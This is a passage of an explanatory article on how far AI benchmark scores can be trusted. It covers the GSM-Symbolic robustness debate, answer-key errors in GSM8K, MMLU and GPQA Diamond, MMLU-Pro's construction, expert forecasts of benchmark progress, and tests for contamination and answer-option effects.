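| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that test questions might have leaked. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The results for the problems with two added clauses are weak evidence for either claim, because those problems are harder and involve more arithmetic.

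Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that much of the apparent effect could be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 versions of the test. But by the usual formula for the standard error, if a model has an 82% chance of solving each problem, its score will vary by about 3.8 points between sets of 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini's scores varied by only 3.4 points.

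The score on the original 100 problems is uncertain for the same reason. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant change, three did worse on the altered problems and one did better. Two of those four results look doubtful because the published scores on the altered problems are identical for the basic and chat versions of Gemma 7B, and again for those of Llama 3 8B, which suggests a copying error. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they analysed the models together.

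They also noticed that the new numbers could be larger than the old ones. In one template, a total of 62 toys became a number between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

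Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had treated the score on the original problems as exact, and they conceded that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions. To address the point about the size of the numbers, they tested two other models and found that both could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) is the most careful re-test. It re-ran 20 of the original open models and compared each problem with its own altered versions, so that differences in difficulty between problems didn't affect the comparison. Eight models showed a significant change in performance. The altered problems had larger numbers on the whole, which accounted for half of the significant results. With four other prompts, some asking for reworded solutions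 and some for a short computer program, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change. Some small models from 2023 and 2024 were therefore sensitive to altered numbers, partly because of arithmetic and partly because of the prompt, but this doesn't establish that language models in general can't reason.

### Irrelevant remarks and newer models

The statistical objections do not explain away the drop on GSM-NoOp, which Ivanova and colleagues found in all 25 models. But the problems themselves may be ambiguous. If someone asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five are small, a reader may reasonably wonder whether to count those five.

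*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new test of this doubt with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 made new ones by adding a remark to each of 945 altered problems. All three models did much worse on the full set, with drops similar to those in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the remarks to be truly irrelevant. On those problems, the models lost between zero and two points, which chance could explain.

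GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1% in the original experiment but barely fell on the 117 screened problems, so better models can't be the whole reason the effect disappeared. Ambiguous remarks probably caused much of the original drop. However, a language model screened the problems, and its choices may have favoured remarks that language models easily ignore. When Claude Opus did the screening, it often disagreed with GPT-5.5, but the drop was again too small to distinguish from zero.

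Some of the 2024 mistakes were real, however. One problem lists the current prices of school supplies Liam is buying, and the question is how much he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off, although last year's prices don't affect what he pays now.

The good results for recent models also come from problems in English. MGSM-Pro, a test listed on the *Kosei Uemura* page of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, applies the same method to nine languages. Changing the digits still caused large drops in scores in many of the languages with little training text.

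### Consistency on tasks that models have mastered

Zhang and colleagues suspected that mastery protects a model against superficial changes. If so, a model's answers should become more consistent as its score rises. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested this with nine open models and six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA but not GSM8K. They took 100 questions from each benchmark and asked each one in 24 ways, varying the wording, the number of solved examples, the random characters around the text and a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

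Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently. If their errors had been random, that share would have been 33% to 54%.

Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is automatic, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. The comparison with random errors is meant to correct for this, but it assumes that all questions are equally hard. A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same few difficult questions, which makes it look more consistent than random errors would, even if it has no special resistance to rewording. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. Two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was consistent on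 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

The result is consistent with GSM-Symbolic, where changing the numbers hardly affected GPT-4o's performance but did affect that of several weaker models. However, it applies only to rewordings that keep the meaning, not to new numbers or extra clauses. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further and conclude that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, mastered tasks. Whether that holds for school arithmetic depends on what causes the last few per cent of errors.

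### Platinum benchmarks: removing the faulty questions

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked the common assumption that when scores on a test stall at about 95%, the remaining errors are the test's fault. They gave each question from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed faulty questions. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

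Reviewers removed 26 faulty problems from a random sample of 300 in GSM8K and corrected the answer to one more. In one of the faulty problems, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The reviewers found errors in 9% of the sample, whereas GSM8K's creators had estimated under 2%. The true figure could be higher, because the reviewers missed any faulty question for which every model gave the official answer.

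Before the cleaning, models averaged 10.1 errors on the 300 problems, and afterwards they averaged 5.2 on the remaining 274. The 27 faulty problems accounted for only about five errors per model, so models usually gave the official answer even when the question didn't make sense. They may have guessed what the writer meant or seen the answer before. A model can therefore score above 91% on GSM8K even though 9% of the sampled problems were faulty.

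About half of the models' errors therefore came from flaws in the test, and the rest were real mistakes. No model solved every problem in the cleaned set. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini came closest with one error each, while o1 made two, GPT-4o's August 2024 version four, Gemini 2.0 Flash eight and Mistral Small 19. A gap of one or two errors in 274 problems means little, but the gap between one and 19 is far too large to be chance.

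Faulty questions can hide such differences. Suppose two models each get ten of the 300 original problems wrong, so both have a saturated score of 96.7%. The first makes eight of its errors on faulty problems, and the second makes only two on them. Removing the faulty problems leaves the first model with two errors and the second with eight, a difference that would matter to a company that needed dependable arithmetic.

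Real failures can also go unnoticed among the faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues read the errors that remained after cleaning and found that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up when a division had already given a whole number. In one problem, 4,422 pupils travel in buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then added a bus because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". When they generated more problems of this kind with prime numbers as answers, the model made the same mistake 20% of the time.

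## MMLU: exam questions, answer-key errors and early forecasts

MMLU reuses existing questions, unlike GSM8K, whose problems were written for the test. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate and undergraduate students collect 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the Graduate Record Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no trespassing" sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model has to pick the option that correctly explains whether he can claim damages.

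MMLU has no large training set, because its makers wanted to measure what models learn from internet text. They wrote that a successful model would have to "possess extensive world knowledge, and develop expert-level problem solving ability". The first results suggested that a model could have one without the other. GPT-3 scored 47.4% on college medicine but 29.9% on elementary mathematics. It could describe the rules for the order of operations but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

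### Faulty questions and the ceiling

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the benchmark's questions were sound. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. They looked for each question's original source, then judged whether the question was clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether MMLU's official answer was that option. The reviewed set is called MMLU-Redux.

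| Type of error | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | A copying error splits one option into two | 0.44% |
| No correct option | The right answer vanished when someone cut five options to four | 0.62% |
| Several correct options | Two logical formulas mean the same, but only one counts as right | 1.54% |
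| Wrong official answer | The source gives B and MMLU gives C | 1.42% |

Faulty questions make up an estimated 6.49% of MMLU. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 sampled questions, including 33 with the wrong official answer. Nine subjects had no errors in the sample. But Virology is small, and Professional Law, with 1,534 questions and an error rate of 18%, probably contains about 30% of all the faulty questions. The overall estimate is less certain than a sample of 5,700 suggests, because 100 sampled law questions represent a tenth of the test. Sampling error could change the estimate by about one percentage point either way.

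A solver that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score 93.5% on MMLU. The real ceiling is higher, because a model can match the official answer to an unclear question by guessing what the writer meant. The ceiling is about 96% if the solver matches the official answer on half of the unclear questions, half of those with several correct options, a quarter of those with no correct option, and none of those with a wrong official answer.

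Scores flattened well below either figure. More than a year after GPT-4 came out, the leading models were still between 86% and 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, suggested that faulty questions had kept the models from scoring higher. MMLU-Redux doesn't support this, since a model at 87% was still at least six points short of the ceiling. Progress had therefore stalled before the ceiling, and scores came close to it only when o1-preview reached 92.3%. A later score of 98% or 99% would be reason to suspect leaked answers, because the model would have to match official answers that are wrong.

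### Did the errors change the ranking?

Gema and colleagues also compared how ten leading models ranked with and without the faulty questions, and reported large changes. They reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to first in Virology, but the 16th place is on a public leaderboard with dozens of models, while the first place is among the ten. Within those ten, Llama rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models were three questions apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

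Faulty questions can't explain the largest change in score. GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% in Human Sexuality, where only 17 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty. If a model gets 91 of 100 questions right, removing 17 questions leaves it with at least 74 right out of 83, or 89%. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in how a program read the model's answers. MMLU-Redux is good evidence about MMLU's ceiling, but much weaker evidence that MMLU's errors misled people about which model was best.

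### Leaked answers and shortcuts

MMLU's questions were online before the benchmark existed, so models could have read them in training. Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 did better in subjects whose questions it assigned a high probability, a sign of memorisation that Zhang and colleagues later also used for GSM8K. GPT-3 tended to do worse in those subjects. Across all 57 subjects, the correlation between the probability of the questions and GPT-3's accuracy was −0.56 when it saw solved examples first. Many questions also came from documents that kept the answers on separate pages. The check compared whole subjects, so it could have missed a few memorised questions, and it did not cover models trained after MMLU itself went online.

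Faulty questions offer a better way to check whether later models have memorised the test. A model that has memorised it should reproduce wrong official answers, even where knowledge of the subject would lead to a different answer. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in Professional Law and Formal Logic, and suggested memorisation as a possible cause. But most of the faulty questions in both subjects had more than one correct option, and others in the law set didn't specify that US law applied. A model that applies US law to those questions will often match the official answer without having seen it.

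Virology has far more wrong official answers, and its results instead suggest that GPT-4o had not memorised them. The model scored 60% on the whole subject but 91% on the sound questions, which implies that it matched the official answer on only about 37% of the faulty ones. It could have reached 37% by matching the official answers only on questions that were unclear or had several correct options. If it had memorised the official answers, it would have done much better on the other faulty questions.

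Other checks test individual questions. A researcher can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. Knowledge of virology doesn't tell anyone which wrong answers an examiner wrote, so a model that gives the exact words has probably seen the question. Researchers can also reorder the options, which catches a model that has only memorised the letter of the correct answer. A drop in score after reordering is harder to interpret, because some models favour certain letters. The most thorough check is to write new questions on the same subjects and keep them private, as Zhang and colleagues did for school arithmetic. This is more difficult for MMLU, because someone has to show that a new law question is as hard as an old one.

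A model can also score well without knowing the answers, by ruling out options that look wrong. Wang and colleagues suspected that MMLU made this too easy by offering only three wrong options. They also found that MMLU scores varied by 4 to 5 points across 24 different prompts for the same questions. That is several times the roughly one-point gap between GPT-4o and its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo.

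### MMLU-Pro: more options and harder questions

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro in several steps:

1. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly.
2. They added problems from a science website and from two existing sets of university-level problems.
3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote six more wrong options for each question, to bring the total to ten.
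4. Experts removed bad questions and wrong answers. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagged "wrong" options that might be right, and experts checked those too.

The finished MMLU-Pro test has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas, with an average of 9.47 answer options per question. Random guessing scores about 11%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

Wang and colleagues report that scores fell by 16 to 33 percentage points from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, although by their own figures GPT-4o's fell by slightly less than 15, from 87.4% to 72.6%. Most of the drop follows from how the new test was built, so it does not measure how much MMLU had overstated the models' ability. If GPT-4o had answered all 5,886 of the removed questions correctly, its score on the remaining MMLU questions would be about 79%, even with the original four options. Extra options matter less for a strong model. If GPT-4o knew the answer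 to 83% of MMLU's questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it would score 87.4% with four options and about 85% with ten. Real guessing is rarely blind, so the true effect was probably larger.

MMLU-Pro also tests a somewhat different ability. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on it when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. On MMLU, models generally did slightly better when they answered straight away, which suggests that MMLU mostly required recall. MMLU-Pro also separated models better, widening the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo from one point to nine. The effect of different prompts shrank to about 2 points.

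Later models have recovered most of the drop in scores. This is good evidence against the argument that MMLU was weak because models got high scores mainly by eliminating three bad options, since elimination is much less useful when there are nine. The recovery is also evidence that models became better at problems with several steps, because Wang and colleagues had removed many of the questions that even small models could answer from memory.

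The recovery on MMLU-Pro doesn't rule out contamination. Many of the benchmark's questions come from MMLU, and many others come from a public website with full solutions. A model that has memorised the text of a right answer can still pick it out of ten options. The recovery also doesn't show how well models would do without options to choose from.

The quality of MMLU-Pro is also uncertain. Small models tend to fail on faulty questions, so removing the questions they get right leaves a higher share of faulty ones. If all of MMLU's faulty questions had remained after this first step, their share would have risen from 6.5% to about 11%. The experts then removed many of them, but Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro.

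Test makers can repeat this process. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, which adds more wrong options to MMLU-Pro's questions to make them harder. Each round produces a test that separates models again, but the subject matter and many of the questions stay the same.

### Forecasts made in advance

Forecasts made before models pass a test are harder to dismiss than judgments made afterwards, when people who expected slow progress can always call the test weak. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had helped create MMLU, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its professional forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. One of the four was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems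 for which the model has to produce the answer itself.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first predictions with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

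The forecasters had thought scores as high as the actual MATH and MMLU results very unlikely. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly early to Steinhardt, who considered himself less sceptical than most researchers. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because models were so far from solving its problems.

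The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts were due to be settled. The best score before that was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. A single yearly figure can depend heavily on one release, but the forecasters had still given almost no probability to a jump of that size. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, did little better. Steinhardt had paid it about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of that prediction.

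The MMLU forecasts may have missed because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the result without this limit.

Some of the next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that he and the public forecasting site Metaculus both gave well-calibrated predictions for June 2023. The MMLU result, set by GPT-4, was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%. Rapid progress on MMLU was therefore possible to foresee, at least for people who followed the field closely and had just seen a forecast fail.

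A larger tournament ran in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
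| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants greatly overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, so the experts' advantage seems to have been specific to AI. The four AI forecasting failures aren't independent, however, since one general advance in language models would have raised all four results.

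### What a beaten forecast shows

A forecaster predicting a benchmark score has to judge both how capable models will be and how well models that capable will score. Suppose someone expects the models of 2022 to know about as much as a good first-year student, and thinks such a student would get 57% on MMLU. If the models score 68%, they may be more capable than expected, or they may be as capable as expected and the test may be easier for them than it looked. The result counts against the belief that progress would be slow only if the models are more capable than expected.

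MMLU's makers probably misjudged its difficulty somewhat. They thought a high score would require expert problem solving, but models could do well mostly by recalling facts. Forecasters who predicted low scores for the same reason were wrong partly because they misjudged the test. Even so, recalling facts across 57 subjects was a real ability that earlier models lacked, and few forecasters expected models to gain it so soon.

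This excuse is weaker for MATH, because a model can't score well there by eliminating options. But a low starting score is still a poor guide to difficulty. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post noted that researchers had tried only a few models and methods on MATH when the contest began. The reader cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters may have taken the starting score of 6.9% on MATH as a sign that the problems were far out of reach, when hardly anyone had seriously attempted them.

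The Olympiad result is the strongest evidence against the slow-progress forecasts. The problems are new each year, so the models can't have memorised the answers, and human contestants set the standard for a gold medal. Someone who gave this result a 2.3% chance was wrong about AI's mathematical ability, but could still keep their belief about its wider effects by arguing that olympiad problems turned out to be easier for machines than for people.

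Forecasters could make such disputes easier to settle by stating in advance what a model with a given score should be able to do. For example, someone who predicts that no model will reach 85% on MMLU before 2030 could add that a model with that score should be able to handle routine legal queries without supervision. If a model reaches 85% early and can handle those queries, the forecaster underestimated progress, but if it can't, the forecaster overestimated what the test measures.

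## GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions that resist web search

MMLU's questions came from free websites, models could answer many of them from memory, and about one in fifteen was faulty. David Rein and colleagues built GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") in 2023 to avoid these problems. They paid specialists to write new science questions, had other specialists check the answers, and tested whether clever people from outside the field could find the answers online.

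### How experts wrote and checked the questions

The question writers held or were working towards PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry. An expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and another expert tried the new version. Three highly skilled people from other fields also tried each question, with unrestricted use of the web. They spent more than half an hour per question on average, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. The experts earned nearly $100 an hour, and the whole set cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

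The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the outsiders 34%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Blind guessing would score 25%. The experts attributed about a quarter of their wrong answers to their own mistakes rather than to bad questions. Not counting these as disagreements raises the experts' agreement with the question writers to 74%, but the full collection could still contain many faulty questions.

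Diamond is a stricter selection. It includes only questions that most of the outsiders got wrong. For each one, either both experts answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear mistake.

### What "human expert" means on Diamond

This selection makes it hard to say how well human experts do on Diamond, because the questions were selected using the experts' answers. Suppose every expert had a 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Two experts would both be right on 42% of the questions (0.65²). On a test made only of those questions, the original experts would score 100%, but new experts would still score 65%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so new experts should do somewhat better on Diamond than on the full collection, though not as well as the original experts.

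The available figures fit this pattern. Stanford HAI's figure of about 81% for experts on Diamond most likely comes from the original checkers. OpenAI recruited its own PhD holders to take the test in 2024, and they scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted by HumanProgress. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65%, but that figure covers the full GPQA collection.

A widely reported milestone depended on the choice of baseline. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond. o1 scored 77.3%, which beat the newly recruited experts but not the 81% baseline, which o3 passed three months later. OpenAI added that the result didn't mean o1 was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects.

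The comparison also favours people in one way, because the human experts answered questions only in their own field, while a model has to answer questions in all three subjects. A chemist who took the whole test would probably score well below 70%, since people answering outside their field scored 34% even with web access.

### From 39% to 96%

The table shows how scores rose from GPT-4's first result. One early score comes from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, and Epoch AI itself ran the test on Grok 4.

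| Date | Model | Score | Trained to reason at length | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 38.8% | No | Stanford HAI |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | No | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.6% | No | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | Yes | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | Yes | Stanford HAI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | Yes | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.2% | Yes | OpenAI |
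| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Yes | Artificial Analysis |

Almost half of the total rise in scores came between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever leads to success. The model learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, identify its mistakes, and try another approach when one failed.

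Giving an older model more attempts achieved much less. When OpenAI had GPT-4o answer each question 64 times and took its most common answer, its score rose from 50.6% to 56.1%. Epoch AI found that, among models above a certain size, Diamond scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. On that trend, gaining the 26.7 points between GPT-4o and o1 by training larger models would have taken about 170 times as much compute.

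o1's gain over GPT-4o varied by subject. Scores rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. OpenAI's overall and subject scores imply that Diamond has about 86 physics questions, 93 chemistry questions and only 19 biology questions, so the biology result could easily be due to chance.

A sceptic on the blog From the New World argues that GPQA measures specialised knowledge and information retrieval more than reasoning, because its makers kept questions that intelligent people from other fields couldn't answer. Those people's failures do suggest that the questions require specialist knowledge. But if the questions required nothing else, it would be hard to explain why training o1 to work through problems for longer raised its score by more than half.

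Some scientists noticed the same jump in their work. Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, said observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at helping with science since GPT-4, and that o1 had changed this. White is only one observer, but benchmark scores should be checked against outside evidence like his account.

### Sampling error and larger errors

A score of 94% on Diamond has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 91% to 97%. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 is nearly six times its standard error, so chance can't explain it, but the leading models are too close to rank. On Artificial Analysis's list, GPT-6 Astra holds the top two places, with 96.3% and 96.1% at different settings, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is third with 95.3%, about two questions behind.

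Comparing two models question by question is more precise, because both take the same test and only the questions that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. Suppose there are ten such questions. If the models are equally good, one of them will get at least eight of the ten right about 11% of the time. A split of nine to one or wider would happen only about 2% of the time, but it requires a gap of at least eight questions, or 4 points, and few leading models are that far apart.

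Anthropic averaged Claude 3 Opus's score over ten runs, shuffling the answer options in each, because the score varied a lot between runs. Averaging gives a better estimate of how the model does on these 198 questions, but the model could still have scored differently on a different set.

Mistakes in running the test can affect scores far more than chance. *The Metanym Game* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 82 of the 198 questions right, or 41%. The researchers had limited the length of its replies, and 103 of them broke off or otherwise had no readable answer. When the researchers raised the limit and asked those questions again, 13 replies still had no readable answer and counted as wrong. A preview version of the same model has the highest score on Vals AI's list, 95.45%. The risk is greatest for models that reason at length, because they need longer replies.

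Independent tests mostly confirm the companies' figures. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight companies' best models with its own results and found no significant differences. For example, GPT-5 scored 85.7% in OpenAI's test and 84.5% in Epoch AI's. One exception is o1-preview, which wasn't in that comparison. Epoch AI lists it at 50% and OpenAI at 73.3%. That gap is too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't affect the results for later reasoning models. Agreement between two testers rules out exaggerated reporting, but it doesn't rule out leaked questions, which would raise both scores equally.

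### Disputed answers and the ceiling

Two experts can agree with a question's writer and still be wrong, so Diamond's selection process doesn't guarantee an answer key without errors. One physics question about noise in quantum systems is badly worded and has an error in a formula. A physicist could still identify the intended option because it met conditions that any correct answer must satisfy.

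For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, experts rechecked all 198 questions. They disagreed with the question writers about seven and marked those as unreliable. In several cases, one of the original checkers had also doubted the answer. If all seven are faulty, a model that answers every other question correctly would score 96.5% if it misses all seven, or 97.3% on average if it guesses at random on them.

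If these experts are right, GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is therefore about as high as a sound solver could be expected to score. The score doesn't show whether its errors are on the seven disputed questions, but a list of its answers would make that easy to check. The list could also reveal memorisation if its answers matched wrong official ones, as can happen with MMLU.

Another audit, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), used the answers of many models to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each model is. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions it covered as suspicious. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models tended to agree on an option that the official key marks as wrong. Either the key is wrong or a well-designed wrong option misled the strong models, and the statistics can't show which. One flagged question asks which of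 four genomics pitfalls are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors, and even experts could reasonably disagree about the answer.

The two audits found similar fault rates, about 3.5%, although they may have flagged different questions. Either way, the faults are too few to explain much of a rise of more than 50 points.

### Guessing, elimination and missing options

Correcting for blind guessing makes the rise larger. If GPT-4 guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, its score of 38.8% implies that it solved about 18% of them. By the same calculation, a model that scores 94% solved about 92%. The corrected rise is about 74 points instead of 55, because lucky guesses made up more of the early score.

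Elimination is a more serious concern. A model that always ruled out two wrong options and then guessed would score 50%, about what Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o achieved. Reaching 94% takes more than that, but the options can also help in other ways. For example, they can reveal a mistake when a calculation gives a number that isn't listed.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured this by removing the answer options. Some questions make no sense without options, such as those that ask which of several statements is true, so human reviewers selected 126 Diamond questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had only one correct answer. Models answered in their own words, and another model judged whether each reply matched the official answer. On a sample of replies graded by hand, the best automatic judges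 agreed with the human graders about as often as the graders agreed with each other.

Without the options, scores fell by more than 20% across the 17 models, and the best ones reached 60%. Even if the drop was a fifth of each score rather than 20 points, the best models must have scored at least 75% with the options. Blind guessing on the questions it missed would lift a model from 60% to only 70%, so the options also helped in another way. Chandak and colleagues saw that models usually worked out an answer first, and if it wasn't among the options, they tried again or considered each option in turn.

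A high Diamond score therefore depends partly on answer options, which a working scientist rarely gets. That makes the score a worse guide to unaided problem solving, but it doesn't explain why scores rose, because GPT-4 had the same options in 2023. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, but Chandak and colleagues published their 126 questions, so anyone could measure how much the scores of 2026 models fall without options.

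The options may also contain clues unrelated to science. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. The extra wrong options that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro seem to have been easy to recognise, which weakens the case that having ten options prevents models from finding the answer by elimination. GPQA's makers took explicit steps against such clues, but the small model scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger set that others built with the help of language models, where guessing gives 10%.

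### Could the models have seen the questions?

GPQA has been public since November 2023, so later models may have been trained on its questions. But the public web data used to train Claude 3 Opus ended in August 2023, three months before GPQA appeared, so pages about the benchmark can't explain the model's score of 50.4%. Although Anthropic also used private data, some of it from contractors, at least the first 11 or 12 points of the rise were probably real.

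The dates don't rule out leakage for o1 in the same way, but o1 missed about a third of the chemistry questions, which a model that had memorised the whole test wouldn't do. Partial leakage remains possible. This argument doesn't work for a model that scores 95%, because knowing the science and remembering the answers would produce nearly the same score.

New questions are a better check. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark in two parts. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the first part, which has 100 short-answer problems with no options to choose from. One problem gives clues about a chain of chemical reactions, such as the mass of each product, and asks for the structures of five compounds. GPT-5.2, which had scored 92% on GPQA, solved 77% of these problems.

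The 15-point difference doesn't measure how much the GPQA score was inflated, because the new problems had to be at least as hard as olympiad problems, and the writers discarded some that OpenAI's own models could already solve. A score of 77% on these problems is good evidence that the model's ability extends beyond GPQA's published questions. A closer test would follow GSM1k by having experts write new, private questions using GPQA's original procedure.

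### Closed questions and scientific work

Even a perfect score on such a test would not answer the strongest sceptical objection, which is that a model could be excellent at closed questions and of limited use for the rest of scientific work. Each GPQA question is a complete problem that someone has already solved. Scientists have to decide which problems are worth working on, find out what information is missing, and judge whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or the result of a broken instrument.

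The second part of FrontierScience is somewhat closer to that work. Scientists with PhDs or in doctoral training wrote its 60 research tasks, and a model needs at least seven of ten points to pass each one. In one task, the model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-based dye affects the dye's structure and reactivity, and how chemists can make the change. GPT-5.2 passed 25% of the tasks, compared with its score of 77% on the short problems.

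Some of that gap may come from the marking. In the dye task, full marks for one item require the model to explain how the size of a particular ion affects the reaction. The question doesn't mention this effect, so a chemist could give a sound answer and lose the mark. The result is also a year old, and better models have appeared since. OpenAI itself notes that the benchmark doesn't test whether models can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments.

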